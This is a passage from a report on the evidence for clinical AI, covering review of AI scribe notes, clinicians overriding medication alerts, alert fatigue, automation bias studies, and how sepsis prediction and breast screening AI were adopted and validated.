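Supporters argue that AI scribes spread with some assurance of safety, because the task is low-risk and a clinician checks every note. Falk said every serious deployment assumes such a review. Daniel Yang leads AI at Kaiser Permanente, which offers a scribe to more than 25,000 clinicians. He told KFF Health News that made-up content was "quite rare" and that physicians review the notes because the technology is imperfect.

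Human review is a safeguard, but it provides assurance only when there is evidence that it works, and some exists. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut significant errors in notes made with older speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of the 50 AI drafts checked contained an invented procedure. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the procedure, and the least experienced left it in.

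Clinicians in the five-system study saw about 20 patients a week. If one of them used a scribe for every visit, and 5.3% of drafts contained a potentially serious error, a rough calculation gives about one such draft a week. If the clinician caught five out of six, one would reach a patient's record roughly every six weeks. The catch rate comes from a single error, so the true figure could be much better or worse, and most errors in a record would probably never lead to harm.

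How much clinicians edit is an ambiguous sign of how carefully they read. In a pilot at UC Davis, they signed 15% of drafts without changing a word. Medical Economics (2026) took this as a warning that people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, and a brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the same tendency, called automation complacency. But physicians in the pilot had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so a careful reader could have left many untouched. The differences between physicians are harder to explain. The average share of words they changed ranged from 2% to 69%. Some of that is surely a matter of taste in prose, but the drafts probably didn't vary that much in quality.

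In the Swedish data, clinicians who edited a draft spent a median of 93 seconds on it, and that time did not fall significantly as they gained experience, which is mild evidence against growing complacency. But 138,196 notes had no recorded editing. Clinicians may have accepted them unchanged, edited them later in the record system or thrown them away.

Omissions were the most common type of error at UC Davis, and they are the hardest to catch because the rest of the note still reads well. In the emergency department study, physicians who wrote their notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the missing details were minor. To notice that an important detail is missing, the reader has to remember the conversation, which gets harder as the day goes on.

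The best test would compare the visit, the draft and the signed note. In The Hospitalist's article, Anderson said that no research had examined notes after clinicians edited them, and *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) also reported little research comparing real drafts with final notes. Hospitals already hold the drafts and signed notes, so they could do part of this comparison cheaply. But careful review takes up some of the time a scribe saves, so a hospital that found its doctors were reading drafts too quickly would have to give up some of the time savings it had paid for.

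## What makes clinicians override a computer's advice or follow it?

Once a hospital has a tool in use, care changes only if clinicians act on its advice. Clinicians override roughly 80% to 90% of computer warnings about drug interactions, and many of these overrides are reasonable because many of the warnings do not matter for the patient. In experiments with AI tools, clinicians have also accepted advice that was wrong. More trust would help where clinicians override good advice, but it would also lead them to accept more bad advice.

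### How often clinicians override medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's allergies, age, kidney function and other drugs, and shows an alert if one of its rules matches. Hospitals installed these alerts to prevent harm, and the rules usually draw on published evidence. In most systems the doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert.

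Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of how doctors respond to alerts when entering orders. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Many of the studies also assessed whether the overrides were appropriate, and the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
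|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Newer reviews put override rates for drug interaction alerts near the top of that range. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) covered 16 studies and reported a pooled override rate of 90%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

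Doctors override serious warnings almost as readily as minor ones. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about interactions that the system classed as very severe. At a university hospital in Alabama, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*).

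The reasons doctors record for overriding alerts don't always explain the decision. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals whose systems generated 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years. Doctors overrode 95.2% of the alerts and selected no reason for more than a third of the overrides. Of the 13,461 explanations they typed themselves, 68% were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC".

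### How reviewers judge an override

An override rate alone is a poor measure of safety, because ignoring a useless alert does no harm. To judge whether an override was appropriate, researchers write criteria for each type of alert, usually based on guidelines and earlier studies. A pharmacist, doctor or nurse then uses the patient's record to check the decision against the criteria. Overriding a dose warning because the patient has already tolerated that dose normally counts as appropriate.

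In many studies two reviewers judge the same cases separately, and researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Poly and colleagues report values from 0.79 to 0.97, which is excellent agreement, but this shows only that reviewers within a study applied its criteria consistently. Verdicts vary widely across studies. In two studies in intensive care units, reviewers judged 0% and 82% of overrides of interaction alerts to be appropriate. The alerts as well as the criteria may have differed. The reviewers also had to decide how to judge "will monitor", one of the most common reasons doctors gave, which is a good reason only if the doctor did monitor the patient.

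Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, assessed both the alerts and the doctors' responses. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the records behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. They found that only 28 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient, and that doctors had responded appropriately to 353 (92.4%). Among the 28 relevant alerts, however, doctors had responded appropriately to only 13.

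The Seoul figures are rough. Park and colleagues deliberately picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, the sample included only 28 relevant alerts, and the reviewers' initial agreement about doctors' responses was only fair (kappa 0.28). The study also found that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert by deleting the order prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours, so studies that rely on computer logs can make alerts look more effective than they are.

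In other studies, too, a substantial minority of overrides were mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden interaction alerts in American primary care, and reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most, so it probably overstates the problem among their colleagues.

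The number of patients harmed is much less clear. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, found only one study that specifically reported outcomes of allergy alerts, and in it overrides seldom led to adverse events. Among the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, all five that measured adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides recorded an increase. These findings are compatible. If one override in a thousand led to harm, any one doctor would rarely see it, but it would happen about 100 times a year at a hospital with as many alerts as the one in Alabama.

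### Overload or learned disregard?

Alert fatigue occurs when people who receive many alerts become less responsive to them. Researchers have proposed two explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that clinicians are overloaded. They get so many alerts, so few of them informative, that they lack the time and attention to pick out the ones that matter. If so, removing the uninformative alerts would help. The other is that clinicians become desensitised, so an alert works best when it is new and loses some of its effect with each exposure. In that case, a hospital could help by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

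*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

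If overload explains alert fatigue, clinicians who receive more alerts in each visit, and more alerts that add nothing new, should accept a smaller share. Ancker and colleagues could not read more than a million alerts to see which were informative, so they counted repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. After adjusting for other differences between clinicians, they found that:

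- for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder
- for each five-point rise in the share of repeats, they were 10% less likely to accept one
- clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders.

A 30% drop in the acceptance rate with each extra reminder is large enough that adding one can reduce the number a clinician accepts. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, an average of 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the expected acceptance rate falls to 14% and the total to 0.56. With a fifth, the rate falls to 9.8% and the total to 0.49.

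To test whether clinicians learn to ignore reminders, Ancker and colleagues followed six of them for at least six months after launch. Only one, for flu vaccination in people over 65, showed an early peak and then a drop, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

The test favours the overload explanation but doesn't settle the matter. It compared clinicians with one another, and those with many reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients. It also covered only six new reminders, and the clinicians already had dozens of others, so they may have learned to ignore reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

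More recent evidence suggests that doctors keep responding to alerts that are usually relevant. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that appear when a patient has a gene variant that slows the breakdown of common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of these in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024, with no significant trend. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. The published counts imply a rate of about 96% for the remaining patients. Clinicians seem to have discounted the alert when they thought they already knew the answer. Neither explanation of alert fatigue fully accounts for this.

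### How an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms

A tool can have good accuracy figures and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Researchers usually describe accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool correctly leaves alone. A clinician looking at an alarm needs a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on how common the condition is:

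positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Take an invented group of 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the condition, and a tool with 80% sensitivity.

| | 90% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 10 |
| Patients with the condition whom the tool misses | 4 | 4 |
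| Share of alarms that are correct | 14% | 62% |

At 90% specificity, six out of seven alarms are false because the tool wrongly flags a small share of the very large group of patients without the condition. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this problem. The tool classifies about 90% of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a tool that never raised an alarm would classify 98% correctly and miss every case.

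The same product can therefore be useful in one clinic and a nuisance in another. In the 2018 trial of AI eye screening, about 24% of participants had more than mild disease, and roughly three-quarters of the software's referrals would be correct in a similar group. In a group where only 2% had it, about 16% would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. A hospital can't tell from the trial result, or from the clearance based on it, what share of referrals would be correct for its own patients unless it knows how common the condition is among them.

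Checking false alarms takes time that clinicians could spend on other patients. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, clinicians using the tool with 90% specificity spend nine and a half hours finding 16 patients, or 36 minutes per patient. With the 99% specificity tool, they spend about eight minutes per patient. They may also know about some of the 16 already, which makes the time harder to justify.

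Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may match their response to an alarm's record, reacting about as often as it proves right. If clinicians did this with the tool whose alarms are right 14% of the time, and could not tell correct alarms from false ones, they would act on about two of the 16 correct alarms. At 99% specificity, they would act on about 10. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% at the lower specificity would increase the correct alarms to 19, but clinicians would act on only about three. On these assumptions, a developer who wants to help more patients should cut false alarms before trying to catch more cases. Regulators and researchers often assess detection and false alarms without asking how clinicians will respond, so a tool can pass accuracy tests and still change little about care.

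Medication alerts often have the same weakness. The software in Alabama could warn about a drug in the same class as one on the patient's allergy list, and only 9.7% of alerts involved the listed drug itself. For 70% of the alerts, the patient had previously received the drug that set off the warning. In the Saudi hospitals, a doctor who made up a 9 mg dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from tablets of different strengths could set off several duplicate-drug warnings. Alsaidan and colleagues found that 80% of a sample of alerts were triggered correctly under their rules, and that doctors had been right to override 79%.

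### What gets clinicians to act

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) is the best summary of what decision support achieves in practice. It pools 122 controlled trials, most of them randomised, with 1.2 million patients. In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received the care that the system would have recommended. Decision support raised this share by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), to about 45%, so more than half of the patients still did not receive that care.

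Patients' health changed even less, with a median improvement of 0.3 percentage points in the 30 trials that measured outcomes such as blood pressure control. A small gain can still be worthwhile in vaccination, for example, where each extra patient vaccinated benefits directly. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review that searched the literature to the end of 2024, still describes the effect of drug-interaction software on patients as unproven.

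Low use accounts for part of the shortfall. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, combined 55 trials and found that clinicians used the system, or responded to it, in 34.2% of the cases where they could have. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible trials reported this figure. When a trial that doesn't report it finds no benefit, readers can't tell whether the advice was poor or clinicians never looked at it. Uptake was higher where the developers had checked the quality of the patient data behind the advice, and where they had addressed other obstacles to the change they wanted, such as the cost of a drug.

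In a quarter of the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, care improved by between 10 and 62 points, well above the average. Systems that made clinicians give a reason for declining the advice did 4.8 points better than others, and systems that let them carry out the recommendation on the same screen did 4.4 points better. These comparisons are between different trials, so other features of the trials could explain the differences. Kwan and colleagues tested a long list of features, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

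Only 17 of the 122 trials considered alert fatigue in their design, and those 17 did not have significantly better results. This is weak evidence against reducing alerts, because designers can consider alert fatigue without removing many alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts, so pharmacists still overrode most of the alerts that remained.

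In a larger trial in 2018 and 2019, nine Dutch intensive care units switched in random order to a system that warned only about drug combinations with a high risk for intensive care patients. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Because the trial measured the drugs that patients received, a doctor who dismissed an alert and prescribed again could not count as a success. But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the trial compared targeted alerts with none in the other four, and the 12% does not isolate the effect of showing fewer alerts.

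Hospitals could remove many irrelevant alerts with simple rules. Masud and colleagues estimate that a hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts because the patient has tolerated the drug. The lower figure is the better guide because it counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The 70% also includes patients who received it only before then, and that earlier dose may have caused the reaction. No one has yet tested whether such a rule is safe in practice.

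A machine learning model trained on past responses can pick out less obvious circumstances in which clinicians almost never accept an alert. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes alerts that urged a cholesterol test for a patient in a hospice, or weight loss during a resuscitation. Staff usually find such cases by reviewing alerts by hand, which is slow. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, found only single-site evidence that filtering alerts with such a model is feasible.

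A filter trained on clinicians' responses could learn to hide important alerts from everyone, because clinicians sometimes dismiss them. Doctors in Seoul dismissed 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. Cruder methods carry a similar risk. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that muting a sepsis alarm for a time after it sounds can hide later, more useful alarms. A safer filter would learn from expert reviews of whether each alert was relevant, though these cost much more to collect than clicks.

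Hospitals can also make an alert harder to override. Doctors can dismiss an ordinary alert, called a soft stop, with a click, while a hard stop blocks the order altogether. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version in between. Their system blocked orders that would combine warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. Doctors could override the block only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs.

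According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called this one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The computer randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or to the hospital's usual method, which relied on pharmacists. Clinicians held off reordering the drug for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts with the block and 13.5% without it, a larger change in behaviour than any other measure in this section produced.

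The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. Four patients in the group with the block had waited too long for treatment they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic, although none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that denying it to the comparison group would be unethical.

A rough calculation makes the board's decision look debatable. There were 194 alerts in the group with the block, so the block changed about 85 more prescriptions than the usual method would have, but it also caused four delays. Nobody knows how many of those 85 changes prevented a bleed. The main measure also counted an order as a success if the doctor did not repeat it within ten minutes, even if the patient needed the drug. Hard stops suit combinations that are almost never justified, and this one sometimes was.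 About 300 patients a year at Penn's hospitals still received both drugs, including some with HIV.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and to discount evidence against it. Researchers typically test for it by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and measuring how many accept it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

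| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of up to 60 points overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because radiologists in the right-hand column both lost a correct suggestion and received a misleading one. Of the last 40 suggestions, 30% were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product. A different rating on the scale also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. Still, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

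Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half received correct suggestions, and the others received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group scored about 23 percentage points lower on those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how well the misled physicians would have done unaided.

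*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI advice. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 63% of the time alone, 53% with its advice, and 62% when the system withheld its prediction. Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong could therefore prevent much of the harm from bad advice. However, withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss more cases of disease, perhaps because some took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

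The clinicians who accept the most advice may also be the easiest to mislead. In the New York study, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts. In the selective prediction experiment, wrong advice cut accuracy from 68% to 45% among nurse practitioners and similar staff, and from 64% to 58% among physicians. The margins of error in the second study are wide, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, a hospital that judged staff by how many alerts they accept would not see whether they were also more easily misled.

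Some studies have found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in computational pathology in which AI improved performance overall. In 7% of consultations, however, a wrong suggestion led participants to reverse a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it seemed to make their consequences worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without the AI. Accuracy worsened with the AI in only 0.6% of observations, and improvements were more common.

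These results differ partly because the tools differ in how often they are wrong. Clinicians can be misled only when the advice is wrong, so the overall loss of accuracy is roughly the tool's error rate multiplied by the accuracy clinicians lose when it errs. With the ten-point loss from the selective prediction experiment, errors would lower overall accuracy by three percentage points for a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases, and by 0.2 for one that is wrong in 2%. The more accurate tool would also help in far more cases than it harmed. But clinicians who see an error only once in 50 cases may stop looking for errors, which would increase the loss from each one. Short experiments are poorly suited to detecting that change.

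In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The participants were not treating patients, but the finding is directly relevant to policies that aim to raise trust in AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that showing the reasons for a tool's advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations mattered a good deal to respondents in the Danish choice experiment, so a feature that reassures people may do little to make a tool safer.

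Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. The physicians who had the model may have discounted its good answers or prompted it in ways that did not produce them.

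### Matching reliance to accuracy

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* calls the goal "trust calibration", which means adjusting how closely clinicians check advice according to its accuracy. This is different from raising trust. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors working alone are right in 80 of 100 cases, while tool A is right in 90 of the same cases and tool B in 60. If a campaign persuades the doctors to always follow both tools, they get 90 cases right when advised by A but only 60 when advised by B. If they follow A and ignore B, they get 90 right when advised by A and 80 when advised by B.

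Encouraging doctors to be sceptical of every tool would not work either. Suppose they start to question tool A and correct five of its ten errors, but also wrongly reject nine of its 90 correct answers. They would then be right in 86 of 100 cases, down from 90 if they had followed it blindly. To do better than the tool, doctors have to tell its good advice from its bad, which is hardest when errors are rare and the advice takes a long time to check.

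Evidence of safety can help clinicians decide whether to follow a tool's advice if that evidence differs between tools and applies to their own patients. Doctors would learn more from the share of alarms that proved correct on their own ward over the past three months than from a certificate that competing tools all hold. A hospital that already evaluates its tools locally could show that figure next to each alarm. A system could also display a confidence level for each case, provided that the level is a good guide to whether the advice is right.

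Hospitals would also have to change what they count. A high override rate may mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are poor, and a high acceptance rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody checks it. Reviewers could instead sample cases each month and count how often clinicians rejected correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice. The Seoul study needed three reviewers and 382 cases to do something similar, which is feasible for a large hospital but would be difficult for a small one.

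## Do systems with stronger evidence get used more in practice?

Hospitals do not reliably choose the clinical AI with the strongest evidence. Researchers found in 2021 that a sepsis model installed in hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of cases, yet more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version in 2025. Clinicians responded far more often to a competing system from Johns Hopkins University, but they had started using it before there was any evidence that it might save lives. Germany's breast screening programme was using AI before the final results of the strongest trial of AI breast screening were published. In England, the government is extending AI for chest X-rays to every hospital trust, although a trial found that using AI to prioritise suspicious X-rays did not speed up cancer diagnosis.

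### The Epic Sepsis Model

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it develops. An international guideline strongly recommends that hospitals screen for it, and federal agencies judge US hospitals partly on their sepsis rates. Hospitals therefore wanted a warning system even without proof that a particular one worked. In 2018, Epic released one that ran inside its record system and scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

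Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The model:

- raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%)
- caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709 (67%)
- was right in 12% of the stays where it raised an alert
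- caught only 183 patients to whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

The last figure matters most to a hospital, because a warning adds little if the doctor is already treating the patient. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

Researchers often summarise a model's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

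Karandeep Singh, a co-author, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes the same problem. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

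The first version's performance varied across hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital near the top of that range had some reason to keep the model, but only if it had tested the model's performance there.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

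| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four sites | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or raise far more alarms than it expected. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Following this advice left 10% to 30% of sepsis patients without a usable score before they became ill. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that has not done the same.

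According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Even the University of Michigan was slow to change. Its data on the second version start in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings. Like the other three health systems, it had used the first version for live alerts until it switched. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently to compare them, but couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

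The 2021 evidence seems to have changed the product more than who used it. Epic fixed much of what critics had identified, and many customers moved to the better version. But nobody has published a count of hospitals that switched the model off, which would be the clearest sign that bad evidence affects adoption. Hospitals may find it harder to remove a warning system than to keep a poor one, particularly for a condition the government judges them on.

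### Why clinicians used TREWS

Johns Hopkins researchers developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with continuing input from nurses and intensive care doctors. Over two years in five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient visits, or about seven per 100 visits. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours. They add that clinicians typically respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts from such systems, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff to them.

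Clinicians looked at nearly every TREWS alert and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they judged. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system using Epic's model acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. That is close to the 12% of alerts that had proved right in Michigan, which fits the theory that people respond to an alarm about as often as it is correct. Clinicians looked at TREWS alerts far more often than they confirmed them, so something besides accuracy must have persuaded them to look.

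The evidence on outcomes is better for TREWS than for Epic's model. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, summarises a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis in the five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies roughly 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of 18. But clinicians decided how fast to respond. They may have confirmed alerts sooner when the ward was quiet or the diagnosis was obvious, and those patients might have done better anyway.

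Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies and found that only three, including the TREWS study, had measured the effect of a working system on care or patients. One was a single-centre randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the group with AI alerts received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group.

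The outcome study cannot explain why clinicians started using TREWS. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital between October 2018 and April 2019, when staff had been using it for between six months and about a year and a half. The two-year study came later. Most of those interviewed could not say how TREWS differed from an ordinary rule-based alert, and they didn't think that understanding its reasoning would change their decisions. They gave more practical reasons for trusting it:

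- They had watched how it behaved with different patients.
- A colleague or head of department had recommended it.
- Some had seen descriptions of how its developers built and tested it.
- They could question the developers and have the alerts adjusted for their own wards.
- It was better than the old alert, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept asking for a test even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

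Evidence did matter to some clinicians. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled "the patients that I'm treating". But most seem to have heard about the evidence from someone they already trusted. If a department head reads the validation study and vouches for the tool to 50 colleagues, the study can influence people who never read it.

At clinicians' request, the developers also set this hospital's version to wait for a sign of organ damage before sounding, so that staff could confirm the problem at the bedside. The delay reduced the early warning that hospitals buy such systems for, but clinicians were more willing to act on an alert they could verify. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned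 out to have sepsis. Formal evidence may therefore matter most when clinicians can't check a tool's advice as easily as they can check an AI scribe's note.

These findings come from 20 people at one hospital, and at least one author was affiliated with Bayesian Health, a clinical AI company. TREWS and Epic's model also differ in training data, definition of sepsis and support from hospital managers, so no one can attribute the difference in response to a single cause.

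Stronger evidence has not led to wider adoption in sepsis prediction. Wong and colleagues note that the accuracy of Epic's second version is generally lower than the published accuracy of TREWS and of Sepsis Watch, Duke University's model, although those published figures come from other hospitals. Epic's model runs in hundreds of hospitals, while the TREWS outcome study covered five. Epic already supplied those hundreds of hospitals with their record systems, and suppliers also had a large influence on AI adoption in the national surveys.

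### Breast screening

Breast screening offers a better test of whether strong evidence speeds adoption, because AI for mammograms has been tested in a large randomised trial and most clinical AI has not. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace much of the second reading. It randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to standard screening or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

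*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. The table combines them with earlier results from the same trial, as reported by epocrates and in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a July 2026 position paper.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
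|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | about 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |
| Interval cancers | 12% lower (not statistically significant) | – |

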